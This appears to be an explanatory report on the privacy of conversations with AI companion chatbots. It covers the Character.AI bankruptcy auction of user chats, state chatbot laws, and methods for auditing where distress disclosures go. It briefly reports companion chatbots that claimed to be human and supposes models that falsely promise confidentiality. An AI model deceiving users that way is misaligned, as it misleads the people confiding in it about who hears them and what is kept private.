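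The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, argued that the court could not approve any sale of Character.AI's customer data without an ombudsman. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) quotes the filing. In its policy of July 1, 2026, the company said it "may disclose certain information" in connection with a sale of company assets. The Trustee called this ambiguous because the company did not say it might transfer or sell the data.

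The Trustee also pointed out that the company had updated the policy while "actively seeking to sell its assets", and asked it to account for earlier versions, according to Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026). The sale clause predates the July update. The volunteer news site anoni.net found similar wording in the August 2025 version, according to its *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). People who joined before then may have accepted different terms.

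Character Technologies replied that its policy permitted the transfer and that no ombudsman was necessary, though it would accept one in appropriate circumstances. The company has the better argument on whether the bankruptcy rule applies, because the rule covers policies that prohibit a transfer, and the company's policy permitted one, though ambiguously.

The attorneys general later found a more useful sentence in the company's policy, which told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). A buyer's cash is plainly monetary consideration. The company can answer that it used "sell" in the sense of California's privacy law, whose definition of a sale excludes transfers in a bankruptcy, but few users would know that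 definition.

The Trustee quoted a chatbot that told a user it would not share their conversation "unless you give the okay". A chatbot's reply in one chat is probably not the company's "policy", so it may not trigger the bankruptcy rule, even if it would support a deception charge.

In a similar dispute in June 2025, a federal bankruptcy court in Missouri approved a sale of the genetic testing company 23andMe that transferred the genetic data of about 13 million customers, over the objections of five states. According to the law firm Cullen and Dykman (2025), the court relied on the company's privacy policy, which allowed a transfer in a sale, and did not hold that bankruptcy law overrides state privacy law.

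That reasoning helps both sides in the Character.AI case. The company can point to its clause on business transfers, while the states can argue that their own laws still apply to the chats. The buyers also differ. The nonprofit that bought 23andMe's assets agreed to keep the company's privacy policy and add some protections, according to the legal research service Midpage. A court-appointed ombudsman in the 23andMe case had recommended asking customers to opt in.

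#### The $10 million bid

On November 14, Character Technologies chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the platform. The bidder offered $10 million in cash, agreed to take on some liabilities, and would receive $350,000 if the company sold to someone else. The agreement did not require the bidder to keep existing privacy protections and did not limit its use of the data, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

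The company asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge accepted the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer, Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Without the name, neither users nor the states could have judged whether the buyer had kept its promises in other businesses.

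By then the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, who objected that the buyer would not have to honor users' requests to delete their data and could later pass the data to a related company or a new owner without telling anyone. The data for sale included IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. Depending on what triggered a flag, a score could itself reveal that a user had talked about suicide.

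The attorneys general asked the court to leave children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale. They also cited the federal law that bars companies from sharing personal information about children under 13 without a parent's permission.

A report by the ombudsman, Thomson, could test these claims because she is independent of both sides. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), drawing on a statement by North Carolina's attorney general, says her job is to identify privacy problems and propose protections before the company sells any assets. She can only advise the judge, and she had less than three weeks between her appointment and the hearing.

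#### The result of the auction

Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai's platform with a bid worth more than $32 million, Character.ai said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International, and the purchase covers the brand, the apps, the AI models and users' accounts and chats. Disney won a $20 million license to some of Character.ai's technology, which doesn't include the app or the chats. Neither sale is final until Judge Brendan Shannon approves it.

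The company denied that this was "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said that the chats would move with the platform so that users could keep their accounts and characters, and that the buyer would not receive the accounts or associated data of users under 18.

Continuity benefits users who value a long conversation with a character, and a buyer that runs the app has more reason to keep users' trust than a data broker does. But that reason could disappear if the business keeps losing money. The company also said the buyer was committed to high privacy standards, but that commitment protects users only if the contract or the court's order makes it binding.

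Leaving out minors' accounts would meet one of the states' main demands, and it probably would not have happened without their objection. But the exclusion depends on the ages users gave. In 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. That gave teenagers a reason to claim to be adults, and the chats of those who did would go to the buyer.

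The exclusion also does not protect adults who confided in a therapist character. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that companies should at least have to get customers to opt in before selling their data. A buyer would object that many people never answer such requests, so it would lose accounts it had paid for. The judge could reduce that loss by letting the buyer move the accounts but requiring it to delete the old chats of anyone who does not opt in.

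#### Models trained on the chats

Character.AI trains its models on users' interactions, according to a company disclosure that Jones cites. Even after a company deletes a minor's chats, a model trained on them can sometimes reproduce personal details. If the court excludes the chats but allows the sale of the models, the buyer still gets some of the benefit of the chats.

The attorneys general also asked the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive categories of data, and cited cases where the FTC had required companies to destroy models. In 2022, for example, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy any models built with information collected from children under 13 through its Kurbo program. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI built its models.

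Creditors would bear the cost, since the models account for much of the platform's value to a buyer, and a company losing at least $8 million a month cannot wait long. The WW order also followed allegations of specific violations, whereas no court has found that Character.AI trained on data illegally. But the company told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. The ombudsman could use those records to find out whether the problem affects every model or only some, without delaying the whole sale for months.

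### State laws on what a chatbot may do with user input

Utah was the first state to write data rules specifically for mental health chatbots, in a law called HB 452 that took effect in May 2025. It applies to generative AI chatbots that hold conversations like those between a person and a therapist, if the company presents them as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that they can.

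Suppose Nora tells such a chatbot that she has stopped sleeping since her divorce. The law limits what the company can do with that sentence in three ways:

- It cannot sell the sentence or share it with another company. The main exceptions let it send health information to Nora's doctor with her consent, to her health plan at her request, or to a contractor that the chatbot needs in order to work. The company and the contractor must then follow HIPAA's privacy rules as if HIPAA covered them.
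- It cannot use the sentence to decide whether to show her an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. It may still suggest that she see a licensed professional.
- If it advertises anything in the conversation, it must label the advertisement clearly and disclose any sponsor.

Utah's ban on using a user's words for advertising covers a companion that recommends products itself, which an order like BetterHelp's would not. Because Utah's rule protects whatever the user types, an enforcer also doesn't have to argue over whether a piece of data reveals something about health.

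The main gap in these rules is that they don't cover model training. A company that trains its own model on Nora's sentence has neither sold nor shared it, so the conduct that Korea penalized and Kentucky alleges would not violate them. Fines are also modest, at up to $2,500 per violation, although they could add up quickly if each message counts as a violation.

Other states have mostly regulated what chatbots tell people, and deal with data only at the edges:

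| Law | What it requires for conversation data | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's HB 452 (2025) | No selling or sharing of user input, with narrow exceptions; no use of it to target advertisements | The state |
| Illinois's law on AI in therapy (2025) | A therapist needs the client's written consent before using AI with a recorded or transcribed session; general terms do not count as consent | The state, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation |
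| California's SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | Companion companies must leave users' personal information out of the reports they file on suicidal thoughts | Users who suffer an injury, for at least $1,000 per violation |

Illinois also bars companies from offering therapy by AI alone, which avoids the data problem for products that obey the ban. The ban does not protect people who confide in a companion chatbot marketed as a friend.

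Utah's definition has a milder form of the same weakness. A company that markets a companion chatbot for friendship can argue that no reasonable person would think it provides treatment, even if many users discuss their depression with it. On Character.AI, the law might cover conversations with a character named "Therapist" but not those with a wizard character, even though the company stores both in the same database.

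If the law does cover Character.AI's therapist characters, it could affect the bankruptcy. The law has no explicit exception for the sale of a business, so Utah, which joined the 42 attorneys general, could argue that the company may not transfer users' chats with those characters to Smirks and Pangs. The 23andMe ruling leaves room for that argument because the court did not treat bankruptcy law as generally overriding state privacy law. The company would probably answer that a buyer that takes over the whole service becomes its new operator, not the kind of third party Utah's legislators had in mind.

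## Checking an LLM companion that hears about distress

None of the six companies that settled with the FTC over health advertising ran an LLM companion, so anyone reviewing such a product has to rely on cases about questionnaires, drug coupons and period trackers. The reviewer can still work in the same order as the FTC, first checking what the company promised and then finding out where the data went.

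ChatGPT is a useful real example. People turn to it for emotional support, although OpenAI doesn't sell it as a companion. The company has published a lot about how it handles advertising, memory, human review and conversations about suicide.

### Collect every privacy claim, including the model's own

A reviewer should save dated copies of the app store page, advertisements, sign-up screens, help pages, customer service replies and every version of the privacy policy, because they can change. BetterHelp reworded the promise beside its medication question several times, and Hims & Hers is defending itself with a policy that may date from after most of the alleged sharing.

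AI companies also change their terms often. OpenAI had at least three versions of its US privacy policy in 2026. The April 30 version stated for the first time that OpenAI receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with outside marketing partners, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026). The May 18 version, OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), replaced it, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI privacy policy* summarizes another that took effect on September 10. The rules for advertising in ChatGPT changed four times between March and August, as Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*.

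Some privacy promises apply to only one feature. For example, OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page lists a separate Health Privacy Notice. HIPAA normally doesn't protect what people enter into a technology company's health feature, so such a notice may contain the most important promises about that data.

The reviewer should then ask the model, "Who can read this conversation?", "Will the company use it for advertising?" and "Would anyone find out if I said I wanted to die?" The reviewer should ask these questions in an ordinary chat, during role-play and after a long emotional conversation, because the answers may differ.

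Answers can vary even within one app. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips describes asking chatbots on several companion apps in November 2026 whether they were human. On Nastia, one chatbot replied that it was not quite human, while another claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". Pi correctly answered that it was an AI. Phillips was not testing privacy claims, but a user who thinks she is talking to a person has less reason to ask what a company does with the transcript.

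A few tests can easily miss a false promise. Suppose a companion wrongly promises confidentiality in 5% of the conversations where users ask about it. Twenty independent tests would all miss the problem about 36% of the time (0.95^20). With 60 tests, the chance of missing it falls to about 5%.

The closest precedent is the FTC's charge that BetterHelp promised to share health information only with a user's therapist, but a reply that a model gives to one user in 20 is harder to treat as the company's own claim. The reviewer should ask for the company's test results, users' complaints and the privacy instructions it gives the model to find out whether it knew about such replies.

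### Trace a test message

The reviewer can start with a canary phrase like the one Georgiou and colleagues used. A test on a phone reveals only the first server that receives the phrase, so a full review also needs the company's list of suppliers and a record of what its servers send out.

A single sentence said to an LLM companion can reach several companies. Suppose Nora says, "I haven't slept since the divorce." One supplier may turn her speech into text, another may run the model that writes the reply, and another may read the reply aloud, as Amazon does for the coaching app Rocky. If she has closed the app, Apple or Google may deliver a notification that previews the reply. An analytics company may receive the conversation's title.

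The reviewer should find out how long each supplier keeps the text, whether its staff can read it and whether it can train models on it. The supplier's public privacy policy may not cover this. OpenAI's consumer policy, for example, excludes content that it processes for business customers through its API, which developers use to build products on its models. If Nora's companion runs on that API, she can't learn from the policy what happens to her sentence. She would learn more from the contract between OpenAI and the companion's developer, but users rarely see such contracts.

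Jezebel's tests of BetterHelp show how much intercepted traffic can contribute to a case. But BetterHelp is a weaker comparison when an app sends messages to a model provider, because a chatbot can't reply unless a model receives the message. Sending text to a model provider is most likely to be illegal if the company promised that nobody else would receive it, or if the contract lets the provider use it for its own purposes.

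### Read the event names

A companion app's events might reveal distress through the name of a character ("Grief Counselor"), a paid feature ("anxiety toolkit") or a safety message the app displayed. The reviewer should ask for every event, the data attached to it and an explanation of any codes. The reviewer should also check messages between the company's marketing staff and the advertising platform, because Hims allegedly told Meta what code words like "Apollo" meant.

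An outside tester can look for these events by comparing two conversations. She talks to the companion about gardening and records the traffic, then repeats the session but mentions suicidal thoughts. If an event appears only when she mentions suicide, it deserves attention even if its name is meaningless. She should repeat both sessions several times to rule out coincidence.

The case against Flo supports this check most directly, because the app's event names revealed pregnancies. But Flo's users chose from fixed answers, whereas a companion usually has to infer distress from free text, so it may display a crisis message to a novelist who is writing about suicide. The mistaken event can still do harm, because the platform may store a record that links the novelist's account to a crisis.

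The reviewer should also add OpenAI to the list of advertising platforms that might receive events. Companies that advertise in ChatGPT can put OpenAI's own pixel on their websites. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, describes how it works:

1. While someone uses ChatGPT, it creates a random identifier.
2. OpenAI's server links the identifier to the person's account, and the browser stores it in a cookie.
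3. When the person visits an advertiser's website, the pixel sends the identifier to OpenAI along with data about the page.

Buchodi reproduced this on a phone and observed 936 advertisers' pixels across 1,029 web addresses. If a therapy app put the pixel on its intake questionnaire, OpenAI could connect a visit to that page with the visitor's ChatGPT account.

Cox (2026) found in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* that advertisers on ChatGPT can also upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs. OpenAI said it usually deletes the files within 24 hours and that advertisers can target a list only if at least 25,000 users match, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026). The minimum makes it harder to single out one person, but it would not prevent targeting by a large therapy service such as BetterHelp,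 which allegedly sent Criteo more than 70,000 email addresses.

### Find out how the company uses conversations itself

The company behind an LLM companion can use disclosures of distress without sending them to another company. The reviewer has to ask separately about training, advertising, human review and memory, because a user may be able to control one but not another.

#### Training

OpenAI trains its models on users' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026). Users can also choose Temporary Chat, which OpenAI does not use for training. Under the May 2026 policy, deleting an ordinary conversation does not remove content that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the user's account, if the user allowed training. The reviewer should therefore check whether users learn about the default, and can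 change it, before they send their first message.

South Korea's penalty against Scatter Lab shows that training on private messages can break the law, but the case is less comparable to a company that clearly disclosed from the start that it would train on them.

#### Advertising

A chatbot company that sells its own ads can use conversations to target them without sending those conversations to an outside platform. OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026 for users of its Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the current conversation helps determine which ad appears, and past chats and memories can also be used if personalization is on. OpenAI says that it does not show conversations to advertisers and that ads cannot appear near discussions of mental health.

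The mental health rule limits where an ad can appear, but does not explicitly limit which past chats can influence it. Suppose Nora writes about her depression on Monday and asks about flights on Friday. An ad beside her flight question would comply with the rule even if Monday's conversation had influenced which ad she saw. However, OpenAI says in its privacy policy that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users, which suggests that it would not use her depression this way.

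A reviewer could test this by creating two sets of accounts with the same chat history, except that one set also includes conversations about depression. The reviewer would then ask the same everyday questions from every account and compare the ads shown and the advertising topics that OpenAI lets users view. The test needs many accounts because ads also vary by chance.

The order against Cerebral and Utah's law on mental health chatbots restrict a company's own use of data for advertising, but the order binds only Cerebral and the law may not cover a general chatbot. Without such a rule, an enforcer would probably have to show that the company had misled users or treated them unfairly.

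European law is stricter. According to *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI's EU policy distinguishes personalized ads, which may use past chats and require consent, from generic ads, which use the current chat and rely on the company's "legitimate interest". Legitimate interest is not one of the GDPR's exceptions for health data, so an ad chosen from a mental health conversation would probably need explicit consent. OpenAI's promise to keep ads away from such conversations therefore matters legally as well as ethically in Europe.

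#### Human review

A companion may tell a user that nobody else will see her messages even though employees sometimes read them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that scan users' content and trained staff who assess the conversations those systems flag. The reviewer should ask what triggers a review, how many people can open a transcript, whether any of them are contractors, and whether the company records each access.

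The FTC charged that former Cerebral workers could still open patients' files, which is a reason to ask these questions. But that was a security failure, and deliberate review for safety is easier to justify. A company that reviews conversations for safety is more likely to get into legal trouble for falsely promising that it never does so than for the review itself.

#### Memory

Many chatbots save facts from one conversation for use in another. OpenAI lets users delete conversations and saved memories, but as separate actions. A tester should mention an invented diagnosis, delete the conversation, and check whether the model's replies in a new one still reflect the diagnosis.

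ChatGPT can also keep notes about risk, separate from its ordinary memory. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short model-written notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or violence. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%.

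That is a good reason to keep the notes, but they are also some of the most sensitive records a chatbot company could hold. They can also be wrong. In OpenAI's tests, they averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how long it keeps the notes or whether users can read or correct them. A reviewer should ask about both and confirm that the advertising system can't use the notes.

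### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Disclosures of distress have commercial uses outside advertising and chatbots. Crisis Text Line, a US nonprofit whose volunteers support people in crisis by text message, had exchanged 219 million messages since 2013, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Suicide hotline shares data with own for-profit, raising ethics concerns*. It shared data from those conversations with Loris.ai, a for-profit software company that the hotline's founder, Nancy Lublin, had spun off from it, according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*. The hotline owned part of Loris.

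Politico reported the arrangement on January 28, 2022, and the hotline ended it three days later. In a statement quoted in the online discussion *Suicide hotline shares data with for-profit spinoff*, the hotline said it had asked Loris to delete the data and that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020. A participant in that discussion objected that Loris would keep the models it had built.

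The hotline said in its defense that it had removed identifying details and that people had received a document explaining how it shared data. But Silicon Republic notes that researchers had already traced anonymized records back to individuals, and that users may not have understood what they were agreeing to. Someone texting a hotline because she wants to die is poorly placed to assess a data agreement. Even with her name removed, her messages may identify her through details such as her town, her job and a recent death in her family.

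The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital rights group, once called the hotline a "model steward of personal data". After Politico's report, EPIC (2022) said it had not known about Loris when it wrote that, and argued that no technique for removing names could justify making money from these conversations. It also pointed out that the hotline had written "Never ever ever" in 2016 when it ruled out commercial use of the data.

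No FTC or state enforcement case appears to have followed. The 2016 statement resembles the promises in the FTC's deception cases, but an enforcer would have faced obstacles. The FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices generally does not extend to genuine nonprofits, although the agency could have investigated Loris, and states can act against charities. The hotline had also given users newer terms, and many privacy laws do not cover properly de-identified data.

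A company that offers an LLM companion could have the same kind of arrangement with a research partner or a sister company. OpenAI's privacy policy, for instance, allows it to share de-identified data with third parties. A reviewer should ask for a list of everyone who receives transcripts in any form, what they pay for them, and how the company tested whether anyone could identify the users.

### Check retention, deletion and transfer

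A reviewer should test what happens to a disclosure after a user deletes it, not just whether it disappears from the screen. OpenAI says it removes deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days, unless it needs to keep them longer for security, safety or legal reasons. Temporary Chats follow the same 30-day limit, with similar exceptions. These exceptions are reasonable, but a conversation about suicide is more likely than most to raise a safety concern, so OpenAI may keep it longer.

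For a smaller company, the reviewer should enter a test phrase, delete the account and later ask the company to search for the phrase in its main database, backups, analytics tools, memory and suppliers' systems. Most of the FTC's orders support this check by requiring companies to publish data retention schedules, but the orders bind only the companies that signed them.

The reviewer should also read what the policy allows in a sale or bankruptcy. OpenAI's policy permits it to transfer personal data to a successor and to disclose data to other parties while they examine a possible deal. Under such a clause, a company that considers buying a chatbot business but decides against it might still see some users' data. This matters for users of Character.AI because a sale of the company is planned. A privacy policy that prohibits transfers of personal data can give users more protection, because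 the bankruptcy rule on customer data would then apply.

### Confidentiality and suicide risk

A system has to process a user's messages to detect that she may be suicidal, and alerting anyone discloses something about her. The company has to decide how much processing and disclosure to allow.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some users in both groups. OpenAI warns that these figures may change because such conversations are rare and hard to detect. The rates may also be higher for a companion that people use mainly for emotional support.

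Each response to a suicidal user reveals her situation to different people:

| Response | Who learns about it | OpenAI's published practice |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot suggests a helpline | Nobody outside the automated system | Directs US users to the 988 crisis line |
| Staff review the conversation | A small trained team | Reviews conversations that its systems flag |
| The company alerts someone the user chose | A friend, relative or caregiver | Gives a general reason, without chat details |
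| The company alerts a parent | The parent of a linked teenager | Shares only what is needed for the teenager's safety |
| The company alerts the police | Police officers, and perhaps others | Does this for imminent and credible threats to other people |

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user choose another adult to be alerted, who must accept the role. If the system detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and staff review the conversation before sending an alert. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour.

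OpenAI treats suicide differently from violence when it decides whether to call the police. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, August 2025) stated that the company was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. Teenagers may be an exception, because the company's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) mentions sharing information that parents "or emergency responders" need.

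#### The case for intervening

Someone may tell a chatbot about a suicide plan she has mentioned to nobody else. If the company only suggests a helpline and she dies, no later remedy can help her, but she can recover from an unwanted call from a friend. Therapists may also break confidentiality when a client is in serious and imminent danger, so a chatbot company that never did so would offer more secrecy than therapy does.

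Supporters of intervention can also point to OpenAI's decision in June 2025 to ban the account of a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, without contacting the police. Eight months later she allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote to the Canadian government that the company had not seen credible and imminent planning at the time, but that under its current criteria it would refer the account to the police.

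This case supports lowering the reporting threshold more than widening monitoring, because OpenAI's system had already detected the account and staff had reviewed it. It also concerns violence against others, and the potential victims never agreed to keep the user's secret.

#### The case for confidentiality

People may disclose suicidal thoughts to a chatbot because they don't expect it to tell anyone. If they fear a visit from the police, some will stop mentioning those thoughts, and the chatbot can't suggest help. Techdirt's *OpenAI's answer to ChatGPT-related suicide lawsuit* (2025) argues that holding companies liable for users' deaths predictably leads to more surveillance and reporting. A company that can be sued for not reporting, but is rarely sued for a mistaken report, has a reason to report too much.

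The monitoring would affect many people who are not in danger. Suppose a service has a million weekly users, 1,500 of whom show explicit signs of suicidal intent, and its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The detector would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag 9,985, so about seven of every eight alerts would be mistakes. Employees can remove many of these mistakes by reviewing the alerts, but they would have to read thousands of private conversations.

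Privacy also matters to people who use chatbots for other confidential purposes. Futurism quotes a public defender who worried that AI systems might report lawyers' questions about crimes. It also notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for chatbot users to have the kind of privacy that therapy patients have.

#### What a company can do

The disagreement depends largely on how many people the alerts save and how many people stop asking for help because of them. OpenAI gave neither figure when it announced its alerts. An opt-in system such as Trusted Contact avoids much of the conflict because users choose in advance who will be alerted. Its main weakness is that the most isolated users may have nobody to choose.

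According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), US and Canadian law allow companies to disclose personal information to officials in an emergency but do not require it. The FTC's advertising cases don't make emergency alerts illegal, since those cases concern disclosures that served the company's marketing.

A company could still deceive users by promising absolute confidentiality and then reading or reporting their messages. It should explain the exceptions to confidentiality before users confide in it, and train the model to give the same explanation when asked. The explanation has to match what the company allows itself to do. OpenAI's privacy policy permits disclosures to protect users' safety and to respond to violations it identifies "in our sole discretion". These grounds are much broader than the police referrals OpenAI describes elsewhere.

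### A worked example: "crisis screen shown"

A hypothetical companion app has 100,000 weekly users, all in the United States. Its makers advertise it as support for anxiety and loneliness. When the app detects a possible suicide risk, it displays a screen with a crisis line's phone number. Each week, 0.2% of users, or 200 people, see this screen. The app sends an advertising platform an event called "crisis screen shown", along with the user's hashed email address.

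The number of disclosures in a year depends on a few assumptions:

| Assumption | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each affected user triggers one event a week | 200 × 52 | 10,400 disclosures |
| Each affected user triggers two events a week | 200 × 2 × 52 | 20,800 disclosures |
| One event a week, sent to two platforms | 200 × 52 × 2 | 20,800 disclosures |
| One event a week, and the platform matches 71% to an account | 10,400 × 0.71 | 7,384 matched disclosures |

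The 71% is the rate at which Meta allegedly matched Hims's lists. The number of people who saw the screen could be as low as 200, if the same users see it every week, or as high as 10,400, if nobody sees it in more than one week. If each person saw it in four different weeks on average, the total would be 2,600. The company should count distinct users from its own records instead of reporting events as people.

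The event contains none of the user's words, but it reveals more than an email address from BetterHelp did. The platform can infer from the event that a particular person may have been thinking about suicide on a particular day.

| Likely charge | Why it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deception under Section 5 | The company or its model told users that conversations were private | Fails if the company made no such claim and did not mislead users by omission |
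| Unfairness under Section 5 | Users could not see the event, and it did nothing to help them | The FTC must show likely substantial injury |
| Health Breach Notification Rule | The app offers mental health support and could, for example, import sleep data from a watch | The FTC's current leadership may not enforce the broad 2024 definitions |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act | The event is an inference about a person's mental health, shared without consent | Users who sue must show an injury to their business or property |
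| Utah's law on mental health chatbots | The company shared information drawn from a therapy-like conversation | The company may argue that the app offers friendship and that the event is not user input |

Deception would be the strongest charge if the sign-up screen promised confidentiality, because the FTC would need to prove only the promise and the event. If the company promised nothing, unfairness would be the natural federal charge. A court might accept the risk of injury more readily here than in a case about email addresses, because the information is more specific.

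The possible payments vary widely. About 1% of Americans live in Utah, so roughly 104 of the 10,400 disclosures would concern people there. If each disclosure counted as a separate violation, the fine at Utah's maximum of $2,500 per violation would be $260,000. About 12% of Americans live in California. If the 1,248 disclosures there concerned different people, and each could claim $5,000 under the state's wiretap law, the total would be $6.24 million. Those users would probably sue the platform, as in the Flo case, and would have to persuade a court that the event recorded part of their conversation.

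The company should immediately turn the event off, both in the app and on any server that forwards it. Renaming it "screen 14" would not be enough, because the platform could still learn what the name meant. If the company says it sent the event so that the platform would stop advertising to people in crisis, it could achieve that considerate purpose by leaving those people out of its advertising lists without telling the platform why.

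The company needs to preserve its logs, code and messages with the platform before it deletes anything, so it can establish who was affected. It should then delete every custom audience built from the event, stop using any lookalike audiences, and ask the platform to delete the data and confirm in writing. If the Health Breach Notification Rule applies, the company must notify the affected users and the FTC. The notice needs careful wording, because an email with "suicide" in the subject line could disclose the crisis to anyone who sees the user's phone.

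The company can keep counting crisis screens to check that its safety system works, but it should keep the counts in its own records and limit access to the people who need them. It could prevent a repeat by blocking every advertising event that a privacy reviewer has not approved. Before each release, a tester could rerun the conversations about gardening and suicidal thoughts and confirm that the advertising platform receives the same events from both.
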